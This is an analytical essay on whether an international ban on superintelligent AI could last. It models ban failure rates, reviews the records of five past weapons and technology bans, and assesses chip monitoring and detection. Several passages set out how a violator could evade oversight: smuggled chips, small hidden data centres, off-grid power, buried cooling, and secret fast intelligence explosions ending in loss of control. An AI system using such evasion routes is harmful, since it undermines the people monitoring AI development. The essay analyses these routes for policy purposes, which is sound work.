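Scouras trusts long projections even less than Hellman does. In his 2019 paper he accepted the compounding argument, writing that even a very low yearly likelihood of nuclear war would make catastrophe nearly certain over enough years, as long as that likelihood didn't decrease. But in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of the Johns Hopkins book, he finds that condition improbable. He argues that the world changes too quickly for anyone to have confidence in a nuclear forecast more than about a decade ahead, and that calculations compounding a steady risk over many years "need to be reconsidered".

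Scouras is right that a figure estimated from the Cold War can't simply be extended over centuries. But a fast-changing world could also become more dangerous, and the compounding argument still holds if the yearly chance of war falls temporarily. If that chance halves in one generation and doubles in the next, the cumulative chance still grows.

Scouras also raises cautions about the estimates themselves. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0% to 100%. The most common range, 1% to 9%, drew only 18 answers, and there was an odd second peak between 50% and 59%. Scouras suspects that intuition on this question is so coarse that people tend to settle on either 1% or 50%. The ten years passed without an attack, which proved the people who had answered 100% wrong, but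 nearly everyone else could still claim to have been right.

He also doesn't expect more formal methods to settle the matter soon. Breaking an accident into steps has worked well for nuclear reactors and the space shuttle, where engineers can list most of the ways a part may fail. But people adapt to each other, and nobody can list in advance everything a frightened government might do. When the US Department of Homeland Security tried to estimate the risk of bioterrorism this way, the National Academies criticized the attempt as fundamentally flawed. Experts, even statisticians, also tend to underestimate how unsure they are.

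Scouras still wants governments to pay for such studies. He argues that if the experts turn out to be deeply uncertain, officials will at least lose their unwarranted confidence that the risk is low. The same difficulty would be worse for a ban on AI, because its designers would also have to predict how governments and companies will adapt to untried rules.

### When the rate is unknown

As the earlier example of a ban that might be sturdy or fragile showed, a ban is more likely to last a long time if its yearly chance of failure is uncertain than if that chance is known and has the same average. The gap widens when the two possible rates are further apart. Suppose the two cases are still equally likely, but the fragile ban has a 5% yearly chance of failure instead of 1.9%, and the sturdy ban has a 0.1% chance. The average is then 2.55%. A ban known to have a 2.55% yearly chance of failure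 would have about an 8% chance of lasting a century, but this one has about a 46% chance.

The average of 2.55% is correct for the first year only, because the fragile bans fail early and drop out of the average. If there are a thousand such bans, 500 sturdy and 500 fragile, about 476 sturdy bans and only about 38 fragile ones are still in force after 50 years. Between two and three of these 514, or about 0.47%, will fail in the following year. After a century, about 452 sturdy bans and three fragile ones remain.

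For a government with a single ban, 50 years without a failure raise the probability that the ban is sturdy from 50% to about 93% and lower its expected yearly chance of failure from 2.55% to about 0.47%.

This pattern is called the Lindy effect. Things that have already lasted a long time tend to go on lasting. A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably stay in print longer than one published three years ago.

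Ord shows that the idea doesn't require old things to have grown tougher by surviving shocks, though its admirers often take it as a sign that they have. He writes that "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." For example, an atom of an unknown radioactive isotope doesn't change as it sits in a box, but somebody who watches it for a year without seeing it decay has good reason to think it belongs to a long-lived isotope.

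Likewise, if the ban in the example was fragile when it began, it still has a 5% chance of failing next year, however far the estimate has fallen. A minister who cut the inspection budget because the estimate had fallen might well be removing what had kept the ban from failing.

A ban could even weaken while a rational observer becomes more confident in it. Ord shows that the Lindy effect still holds when the hazard rate rises as a power of time, for example with its square, as long as the observer is unsure how large the rate was to begin with. The evidence that the ban started with a low hazard rate then outweighs the yearly deterioration. The effect disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially, as in the earlier example of a growing computing overhang, where it doubles every 20 years. A long record without failure would be much less reassuring in that case.

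### A formula for an uncertain rate

Considering only two possible rates is a crude way to represent ignorance. Ord also considers an observer who thinks every rate from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. After t years without a failure, the expected hazard rate is close to 1/t if t is large enough, which is about 2% a year after 50 years and 1% after 100.

A gamma distribution is more flexible. It is a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, and two numbers, a and b, determine its form. If the hazard rate follows such a distribution, its average is a/b, and a smaller a means greater uncertainty around that average. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over all the possible values of the hazard rate λ gives

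S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a

where S(t) is the probability that the ban survives t years. After t quiet years, the expected hazard rate is

a / (b + t)

Roughly, b acts like the number of years already observed, and a acts like the number of failures in those years. Each year without a failure adds one to b and nothing to a, so the expected rate falls.

If a is 1 and b is 100, the average hazard rate is 1% a year, and the ban has a 50% chance of surviving a century and a 9% chance of surviving a millennium. If the rate were known to be exactly 1%, these chances would be 37% and about 0.005%. With a at 4 and b at 400, the average is still 1%, but the observer is more certain of it, and the chances are 41% and 0.7%. Two people who both put the risk at about 1% a year can therefore differ more than tenfold on the ban's chance of lasting a thousand years, purely because one of them is less sure of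 the rate.

In these models, a ban still fails eventually. In the example of the sturdy and the fragile ban, where the yearly chance of failure is at least 0.1%, the chance of survival is 18% after 1,000 years and about 0.3% after 5,000. The gamma distribution allows rates arbitrarily close to zero, so the chance of survival falls much more slowly, but it still tends to zero.

If the yearly chance of failure is constant, a ban can last forever only if that chance might be exactly zero. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a ban can never fail and a 90% chance that it fails at a rate of 1% a year. The ban's survival probability then levels off at 10%. After 500 years without a failure, the observer should be about 94% sure that the ban can't fail.

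It is hard to see what could justify assigning a 10% chance to a yearly failure rate of exactly zero. A zero rate means that no government, company or accident could ever defeat the ban, and nobody could know that on the day it was signed. Yet over very long periods, the whole forecast depends on that 10%. A ban could also last forever if its failure rate actually fell from year to year, but that would require a change in the ban or the world, and observing the ban for longer would not cause one.

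### A ban with no record

An AI ban would start with no record of years without a failure, so Laplace's rule would give it a 50% chance of failing in its first year. Applying the rule to months instead of years would raise that estimate to 92%. Neither figure is useful, because without data the result comes entirely from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely. After 80 years without a failure, counting in months or years would give almost the same result.

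Another rule, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, predicts how much longer something will last from its age alone. If an observer comes across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95% chance that its remaining life will be between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. Ord reports that Gott tested this on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted limits.

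For a ban that is one year old, the rule gives a range of nine days to 39 years for how much longer it will last. The rule gives no estimate on the day a treaty comes into force. It also depends on observing the ban at a random moment in its life, which people deciding whether to sign a treaty are not doing. Ord thinks estimates like this are a good starting point when only the ban's age is known, and that more specific knowledge should replace them.

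Waiting for a track record would be slow and dangerous. In the example with even odds on 0.1% and 5%, the expected yearly chance of failure takes about 30 years without a failure to fall below 1%. If the ban is fragile, there is a 79% chance that it fails before then. Governments would therefore usually discover that a ban was fragile when somebody built the technology, and they couldn't go on collecting evidence after that first failure.

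Governments might learn faster from breaches and lapses that don't cause irreversible failure, just as engineers could have learned from Concorde's burst tyres. A treaty organisation could record every attempted violation, how far it got and what stopped it, and estimate the risk of each step separately. This would work only for the violations it detected, and some might go undetected even in a year with no recorded breach.

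Before a ban exists, it has no track record, so any estimate of its yearly chance of failure has to start from a judgement about how durable such bans usually are. The best available evidence for that is how earlier bans on other technologies have fared.

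## What the record of past technology bans shows

Governments have banned several technologies indefinitely, and five of these bans have long records and well-documented violations. They cover nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and changes to human embryos that pass to later generations.

Each record gives two yearly rates. The violation rate is the number of known serious violations divided by the number of full years the ban has been in force, up to December 2026. A violation is serious here if somebody bound by the ban made the forbidden thing or ran a secret programme to make it. Incomplete paperwork doesn't count. The collapse rate covers only the end of the ban, when its members leave or stop treating it as binding.

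None of the five bans has collapsed. Laplace's rule estimates the collapse rate as 1/(n + 2) after n years without a collapse, which is more believable than the rate of zero that simple division would give. The 95% upper limit shows how high the rate could still be.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. It has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Members other than the five recognised nuclear states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites.

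Eight members have broken their inspection agreements badly enough for the IAEA to issue special reports, beginning with Iraq in 1991. Most observers consider five of those cases serious, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*. The other three, in Romania, South Korea and Egypt, each took a single report to settle. The dates below are approximate because the governments hid the work.

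| Member | Secret work began | Came to light | Years hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 |
| Libya | early 1980s | 2003 | about 20 |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 |
| North Korea | 1989 | 1992 | 3 |
| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 |

Only North Korea is known to have built a bomb. It joined the treaty in December 1985, but its full inspection agreement didn't take effect until April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. North Korea removed fuel rods from a reactor in 1989 and was found in 1992 to have made false declarations, according to IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations*. The rods may have given it enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

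North Korea froze its plutonium work in 1994 in exchange for aid, then secretly began acquiring the means to enrich uranium. American officials confronted it about this in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* records. No other member has left the treaty. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

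Five serious violations in 56 years is a rate of 5/56, or 8.9% a year. With no collapse in that time, Laplace's rule gives a 1/58, or 1.7%, chance of collapse each year. The 95% upper confidence limit on that chance is 5.2%.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is in poor shape. Its members review it every five years, and in May 2026 they failed for the third review in a row to agree on a closing document. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded them that their legal obligations remained. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, according to Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties*. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and a second war began in February 2026. By October, withdrawal from the treaty was on the Iranian parliament's agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer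 to its first nuke?*, though Iran was still a member and would have to give three months' notice to leave.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing an AI ban by force. Many Iranian lawmakers give such attacks as a reason to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In a statement reported by the Tehran Times (*130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*), they complained that inspections had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies choose targets. So force may stop one violation but also make membership less attractive. If Iran left, the treaty would have lost two members in 56 years, but it would collapse only if many others followed.

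### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It came into force in March 1975 and had 186 parties at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. State Department (2025).

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the first day. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the original British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons work. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research and production sites, and at least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of being ordered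 to.

The American government accused the Soviet Union of cheating in 1984, but the best evidence came in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. By then the violation had gone on for more than 14 years. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to stop, without success. Russia's deputy foreign minister admitted in September 1992 that the work had continued until that March, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

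Outsiders still don't know whether the Soviet biological weapons programme ended. Leitenberg noted in 2014 that three Russian military laboratories remained closed to foreign inspectors. The US State Department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and runs an offensive one, which Russia denies. The department also believes that North Korea, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, is violating it. South Africa's apartheid government ran a secret chemical and biological programme from 1981, and most of the details came out only in the 1990s.

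That is three serious violations in 51 years, or 5.9% a year. The State Department has also raised concerns about China and Iran without finding either in current violation. Counting both would raise the rate to 9.8%. There has been no collapse in those 51 years, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of one at 1/53, or 1.9% a year, with a 95% upper limit of 5.7%.

Counting only new violations makes this record look better than it was, because it misses violations that continued from earlier years. Even if the Soviet programme stopped in 1992, at least one member was breaking the ban in each of its first 17 years. If the State Department is right about Russia and North Korea, at least one member has been breaking it every year since it began.

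The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. A working group met in August 2026 to discuss how to strengthen it, including how to verify compliance, and had five negotiating days left to finish its proposals for a 2027 conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in April 1997 and has 193 parties. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, it has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its greatest success came in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared.

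Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its helicopters had dropped chlorine on a town in April 2014, six months after it joined. Victims and doctors reported the chlorine attacks within days, but the investigators took more than two years to say who was responsible. They also blamed Syria for a sarin attack in 2017. The Assad government fell in December 2024, more than eleven years after Syria joined. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, later said that Syria might have more than 100 chemical weapons sites, several times as many as it had declared.

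Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

Syria and Russia account for two serious violations in 29 years, or 6.9% a year. The American government also named Iran and Myanmar as violators in its 2022 report (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*), and counting all four would double the rate to 13.8%. But those two cases mainly involve incomplete declarations, so they are closer to the minor nuclear violations. With no collapses in 29 years, Laplace's rule gives a collapse rate of 1/31, or 3.2% a year, with a 95% upper limit of 9.8%.

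The convention remains in force, but chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* page (September 2026).

### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified it. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Rich countries had to stop making them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

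In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that global emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Emissions should have been falling, because production was banned. A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the rise to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Private factories, rather than the state, had apparently kept using CFC-11 to make foam. The violation had stayed hidden for about five years. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

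Russia had openly broken the rules earlier. It told the other members in 1995 that it couldn't meet the 1996 deadline, and it kept making CFCs until 2000, when foreign money helped it close the last plants.

The Montreal Protocol has had two violations in 37 years, a rate of 5.4% a year. It has not collapsed in that time, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of collapse at 1/39, or 2.6%, a year, and the 95% upper confidence limit is 7.8%. The protocol is probably working the best of the five bans. In 2025 the ozone hole over Antarctica was among the smallest since the early 1990s.

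### Heritable genome editing

The ban on editing an embryo's genes and bringing it to birth consists of national laws and guidelines, since no worldwide treaty forbids it. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice, and none expressly allowed it. China's health ministry had forbidden it in 2003, so the time until the most famous violation is counted from that year.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in 2017. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Reporters uncovered the project about 20 months later, in November 2018, after twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and the government later made implanting an edited embryo a crime.

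One violation in 23 years is a rate of 4.3% a year. With no collapse in those 23 years, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of collapse at 1/25, or 4.0%, a year. The 95% upper limit is 12.2% a year.

Commercial pressure on this ban is growing. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would work towards editing embryos, while three scientific and industry bodies called for a ten-year moratorium. The United States blocks clinical trials through a clause in its annual spending law. Congress first passed the clause in 2015 and must renew it every year to keep that part of the ban in force.

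### How far the two rates differ

| Ban | Full years in force | Serious violations | Violation rate | Collapse rate (Laplace) | Highest collapse rate not excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | 56 | 5 | 8.9% | 1.7% | 5.2% |
| Biological weapons | 51 | 3 | 5.9% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Chemical weapons | 29 | 2 | 6.9% | 3.2% | 9.8% |
| Ozone-damaging chemicals | 37 | 2 | 5.4% | 2.6% | 7.8% |
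| Heritable genome editing | 23 | 1 | 4.3% | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| All five together | 196 | 13 | 6.6% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

For genome editing, the violation rate and the estimated collapse rate are nearly the same, but only because 23 years is too short a record to support a lower collapse estimate. The bottom row treats the five bans as one long record, and there the violation rate is about 13 times Laplace's estimate of the collapse rate. Combining them this way assumes that all five bans have the same underlying rates, which they probably don't.

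The gap grows much larger over a century. At 6.6% a year, a ban has about a 0.1% chance of going 100 years without a new serious violation. Laplace's rule, extended from one year to the next hundred, gives a 66% chance of no collapse. People can therefore use the same history to argue that bans fail or that they last, depending on whether they count serious violations or collapses.

### If the first success is final

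Neither rate measures irreversible failure. The violation rate includes secret programmes that never produced anything, such as Syria's, whose reactor Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007. The collapse rate leaves out North Korea's bomb and the three gene-edited children born from He Jiankui's experiments, because the rules stayed in force afterwards. For a technology that can't be taken back, the relevant measure is the time until somebody succeeds.

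The Soviet Union had biological weapons on the day the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. Russia was making banned CFCs seven years after the Montreal Protocol took effect, and He Jiankui's gene-edited twins were born 15 years after China issued rules against the practice. Syria dropped chlorine 17 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon 36 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. If one successful violation ended a ban for good, all five bans would have failed by 2018.

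Those waits add up to 75 years and contain five successes, a rate of 6.7% a year. At that rate a ban would have a half-life of about ten years.

The figure for nuclear weapons makes the ban look more effective than it was, because it counts only states that had joined the treaty. India never joined and tested a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the treaty came into force. South Africa and Pakistan also built their first bombs while outside the treaty. A worldwide AI ban would also have to stop states that hadn't joined it.

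Most of these violators, however, were copying something that already worked. Chemists had known how to make CFC-11 since the 1930s, and five countries had tested nuclear weapons before 1970. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so a violator would have to invent one in secret, probably with less computing power than the open industry had. He Jiankui came closest to doing something new, but even he used a tool that other laboratories had already tried on human embryos. The 6.7% may therefore be too high for an AI ban in its early years, though breaking the ban would become easier as research and hardware improved.

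### Problems with the sample

With one violation in 23 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true annual rate runs from 0.1% to 24%. For the nuclear record, with five violations, it still runs from about 3% to 21%. The rates in the table are therefore much less precise than their decimal places suggest.

The choice of cases matters at least as much. These five bans are well known partly because somebody broke them, so they can't show how often an ordinary ban is broken. Other bans have cleaner records. A convention in force since 1978 forbids armies to use environmental changes, such as artificial floods or storms, as weapons, and no one has proved a violation. Countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), and that ban has been in force for 28 years without a confirmed battlefield use. A European treaty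 against human cloning took effect in 2001, and no one has produced a confirmed human clone anywhere. Adding these 101 years without a confirmed violation to the 75 years above lowers the rate of first successes from 6.7% to 2.8%.

But these promises may have been easy to keep, since few generals wanted to steer hurricanes and few parents want a clone. Even the biological convention came after the United States decided in 1969 to give up its own biological weapons, with no treaty requiring it. Advanced AI is already worth a great deal of money to the companies building it, so a record of bans on things few people wanted would make an AI ban look more likely to last than it is.

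The opposite problem is that all five bans in the table still exist, because people looking for examples naturally think of bans in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. It had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after 30 years. A 1987 treaty between the same two countries banned a class of ground-launched missiles, also without an end date. It ended in 2019, after 31 years, when the United States withdrew, having accused Russia of violating it. With these two included, the record has two collapses in 257 years, or 0.8% a year. Either government could end these treaties by leaving, which made them more fragile than a treaty with 190 members, though an AI ban that depended on the United States and China might be fragile in the same way.

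Larger treaties can also weaken. Burkhalter (2026) points out in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that several countries have recently left the convention against anti-personnel mines. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but it is not a failed permanent ban because it had an end date from the start.

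Some bans have failed without ever formally ending. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague renewed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", to last until the close of the next conference, which never met. Several major powers had refused to sign, and within a decade both sides in the First World War were bombing cities from the air. A researcher who checked only whether the ban had been repealed would count it as having lasted.

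Undiscovered violations are harder to correct for. At the end of 1990, the nuclear treaty had gone 20 years without a known serious violation, but Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea were all doing secret nuclear work. The IAEA had been checking only the sites and materials that governments declared, and it changed its methods after finding Iraq's hidden programme.

The five nuclear cases stayed hidden for an average of 11 years. If that is typical, most violations that began in the last decade haven't come to light yet, and the treaty has only about 45 years of usable record. Five violations in 45 years raises the rate from 8.9% to 11% a year, which still leaves out any violation that nobody ever discovers. Correcting for the delay matters less for a finished superintelligence, which might become known very quickly.

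It is also unclear which of these technologies AI most resembles. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it more like enriching uranium, which needs rare equipment in large buildings. But better algorithms can spread as easily as a laboratory method for growing bacteria. The nuclear record is the better guide if an AI ban depends mostly on controlling hardware, and the biological record is the better guide if small groups can eventually build the banned systems on ordinary computers.

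### Bans that held against strong incentives

Supporters of an AI ban can reply that the nuclear treaty did limit the spread of a weapon that many governments badly wanted. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Korea and Taiwan had the industry to build a bomb and dangerous neighbours to justify one, but both gave up their programmes under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing the spread of nuclear weapons.

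This is good evidence that a ban can hold back most of the states that might break it, though the treaty didn't do this alone. South Korea could give up its bomb program more easily because the United States promised to defend it, and that promise was credible because the United States kept its own nuclear weapons. Under an AI ban, no state would have a superintelligence with which to protect the others.

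An average over all 191 members is also a poor guide to the few that might try to build a bomb. Most members never tried, and the five serious violations came from a handful of governments with powerful enemies. The full membership has had at most 191 × 56, or 10,696, member-years, so the average is about one serious violation every 2,100 member-years.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments that understand the danger to keep an AI ban willingly. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to rely on this. The United States had publicly given up biological weapons and destroyed its stocks, and the Soviet Union responded by expanding its own programme, possibly because it didn't believe the Americans. For more than a year after the announcement, a double agent run by American agencies told Soviet intelligence that the American programme secretly continued. Leitenberg, who interviewed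 Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that these reports didn't affect the decision to violate the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of his book with Raymond Zilinskas, says they may have strengthened an existing suspicion. If so, a government might break an AI ban mainly because it thinks a rival already has.

The strongest evidence for the supporters' case is that only one of the five secret nuclear programmes has produced a weapon so far, even though they stayed hidden for 11 years on average. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, Libya gave up its own in a deal with the United States and Britain, an air strike destroyed Syria's reactor, and Iran is not known to have built a bomb.

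## How detection and deterrence keep a breach from becoming final

A secret nuclear programme needs years to produce a bomb, which gave other governments time to stop most of the ones that members of the treaty started. An AI ban could survive cheating in the same way, provided that somebody stops each forbidden project before it succeeds. The yearly chance of irreversible failure from breaches is then

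breach rate × missed share

The breach rate is the chance that somebody starts a forbidden project in a given year. The missed share is the proportion of those projects that nobody stops in time.

Suppose the breach rate is 5% a year, which is within the range of past bans, and one breach in ten goes unstopped. The ban then has a 0.5% chance of failing irreversibly each year and about a 61% chance of surviving a century. If only one breach in a hundred goes unstopped, the yearly chance of irreversible failure falls to 0.05% and the chance of surviving a century rises to 95%. In both cases, governments breach the ban about five times a century.

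Stopping all but one in a hundred breaches is a demanding standard. Among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one in five serious secret programmes has produced a bomb so far.

### Adding lapses

Somebody could also build the technology while the ban is out of force. Suppose the ban lapses at a rate of 2% a year. During a lapse, governments restore it at a rate of 20% a year, and developers finish the technology at a rate of 10% a year. The share of lapses that end in construction is

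10% / (10% + 20%) = 1/3

A third of 2% is about 0.67% a year, which is more than the 0.5% from missed breaches. Together they give the ban a 1.17% chance of failing each year and about a 31% chance of lasting a century.

| Change to the example | Yearly chance from breaches | Yearly chance from lapses | Total | Chance of surviving a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50% | 0.67% | 1.17% | 31% |
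| Deterrence halves the breach rate to 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.92% | 40% |
| Monitoring cuts the missed share to 1% | 0.05% | 0.67% | 0.72% | 49% |
| Governments restore a lapsed ban at 40% a year | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.90% | 40% |
| Construction during a lapse slows to 2% a year | 0.50% | 0.18% | 0.68% | 50% |
| Deterrence, monitoring and slower construction together | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.21% | 81% |

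(These totals ignore the fact that a ban can't lapse again while it is already out of force, so the true chances of survival are about two or three percentage points higher.)

When breaches are the only danger, better monitoring raises the ban's chance of survival from 61% to 95%. With lapses included, it raises the chance only from 31% to 49%, because inspectors can do little about a government that leaves the treaty openly. Slower construction helps more in that case.

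Scher and colleagues explain that destroying chips would lengthen the "breakout time", the time between a group's first attempt to create a superintelligence and its success. Their draft treaty nevertheless lets chip production and use continue under monitoring, so that the world can keep benefiting from chips. The drawback is that a government that left the treaty would already have a working stock of them.

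### How much time a violator needs

Breakout time also affects the missed share. Suppose a secret project takes T years, and inspectors are equally likely to find it at any moment and need D years on average. The chance that the project finishes before they find it is

e^(−T/D)

If inspectors take two years on average to find a project, they miss a ten-year project about 0.7% of the time and a one-year project about 61% of the time. If they take 11 years, the average for the secret nuclear programmes, even a ten-year project has a 40% chance of finishing before they find it. To keep that chance at 1%, a project has to take about 4.6 times as long as inspectors take on average to find it.

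Governments also have to act on what the inspectors find. If they need two years to negotiate, impose sanctions and finally use force, they must discover a ten-year project within its first eight years to stop it in time, and the missed share rises from 0.7% to 1.8%. The literature on AI treaties is less helpful on this step. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for monitoring AI hardware but leaves open what should happen after detection. The Soviet biological weapons programme showed that stopping a violation can take years even after others have good evidence of it.

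Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the United States and China track down AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The group thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the scenario's text. The group estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would give inspectors that long to find it.

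### Finding the chips

New chips are the easier part to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, that only three companies make the memory these processors need, and that one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow every new AI chip from these factories to a monitored building. If that failed, governments could shut the factories.

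Chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in, and a public survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the chips.

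Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

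All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a state running secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Cutting off the electricity supply might not help either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers, so a state could power such a site without the public grid.

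Even small hidden sites could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations. If training runs at 40% of an H100's peak speed, 1,000 chips would pass the limit in about a month, and the container of 100 chips would pass it in under ten months. Such a run would be a breach, but it probably wouldn't produce a superintelligence, since ordinary commercial models have used more computation in training. Satellites can't enforce a limit that low, so the draft depends on governments knowing where the chips are.

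Controls on AI chips have a poor record so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. Gathered in one place, those chips could pass the draft treaty's ceiling in about an hour. A treaty would have an advantage over export controls because China would also have signed it and would help count the chips, but a Chinese government that meant to cheat could start with the smuggled ones.

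Building a secret system out of ordinary phones and computers looks much less practical. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports that the largest training run spread over many locations has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised chips. Plan A estimates that one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could link up secretly. As algorithms improve, though, dangerous work will need less hardware.

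People who know about a banned project may expose it even if inspectors can't find the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors would struggle to find an underwater data centre or a well-guarded secret one, but notes that a violator who spread the work across many small sites would need many accomplices. If 200 people know about a project and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 87%. With 20 people, the chance is 18%.

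The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason to doubt the first figure. It ran dozens of sites for years before a senior defector exposed it, so the chance that any one person would talk must have been far below 1% a year.

Using several detection methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each miss 30% of projects would together miss only 2.7%. But satellites and aircraft are both used to spot cooling equipment from the outside, so a state that buries its cooling plant may evade both.

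### If the first success is secret and decisive

Everything above assumes that a violation takes long enough for others to notice. Critics of a ban doubt this, because a laboratory that secretly built a superintelligence might gain an unbeatable lead, or lose control of the system, before anyone outside knew the system existed.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers AI systems that take over AI research and produce extremely powerful successors within a few months. AI companies might well want to do this in secret. If a project took three months and inspectors needed two years on average to find it, 88% of such projects would finish before being found. If the chance of a breach were 5% a year, the ban would have a 4.4% chance of failing each year and about a 1% chance of lasting a century.

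The same post lists reasons secrecy might fail. Companies may need customers to help improve their models, foreign spies would probably find out, employees might talk, and the electricity and computing needed would be hard to hide.

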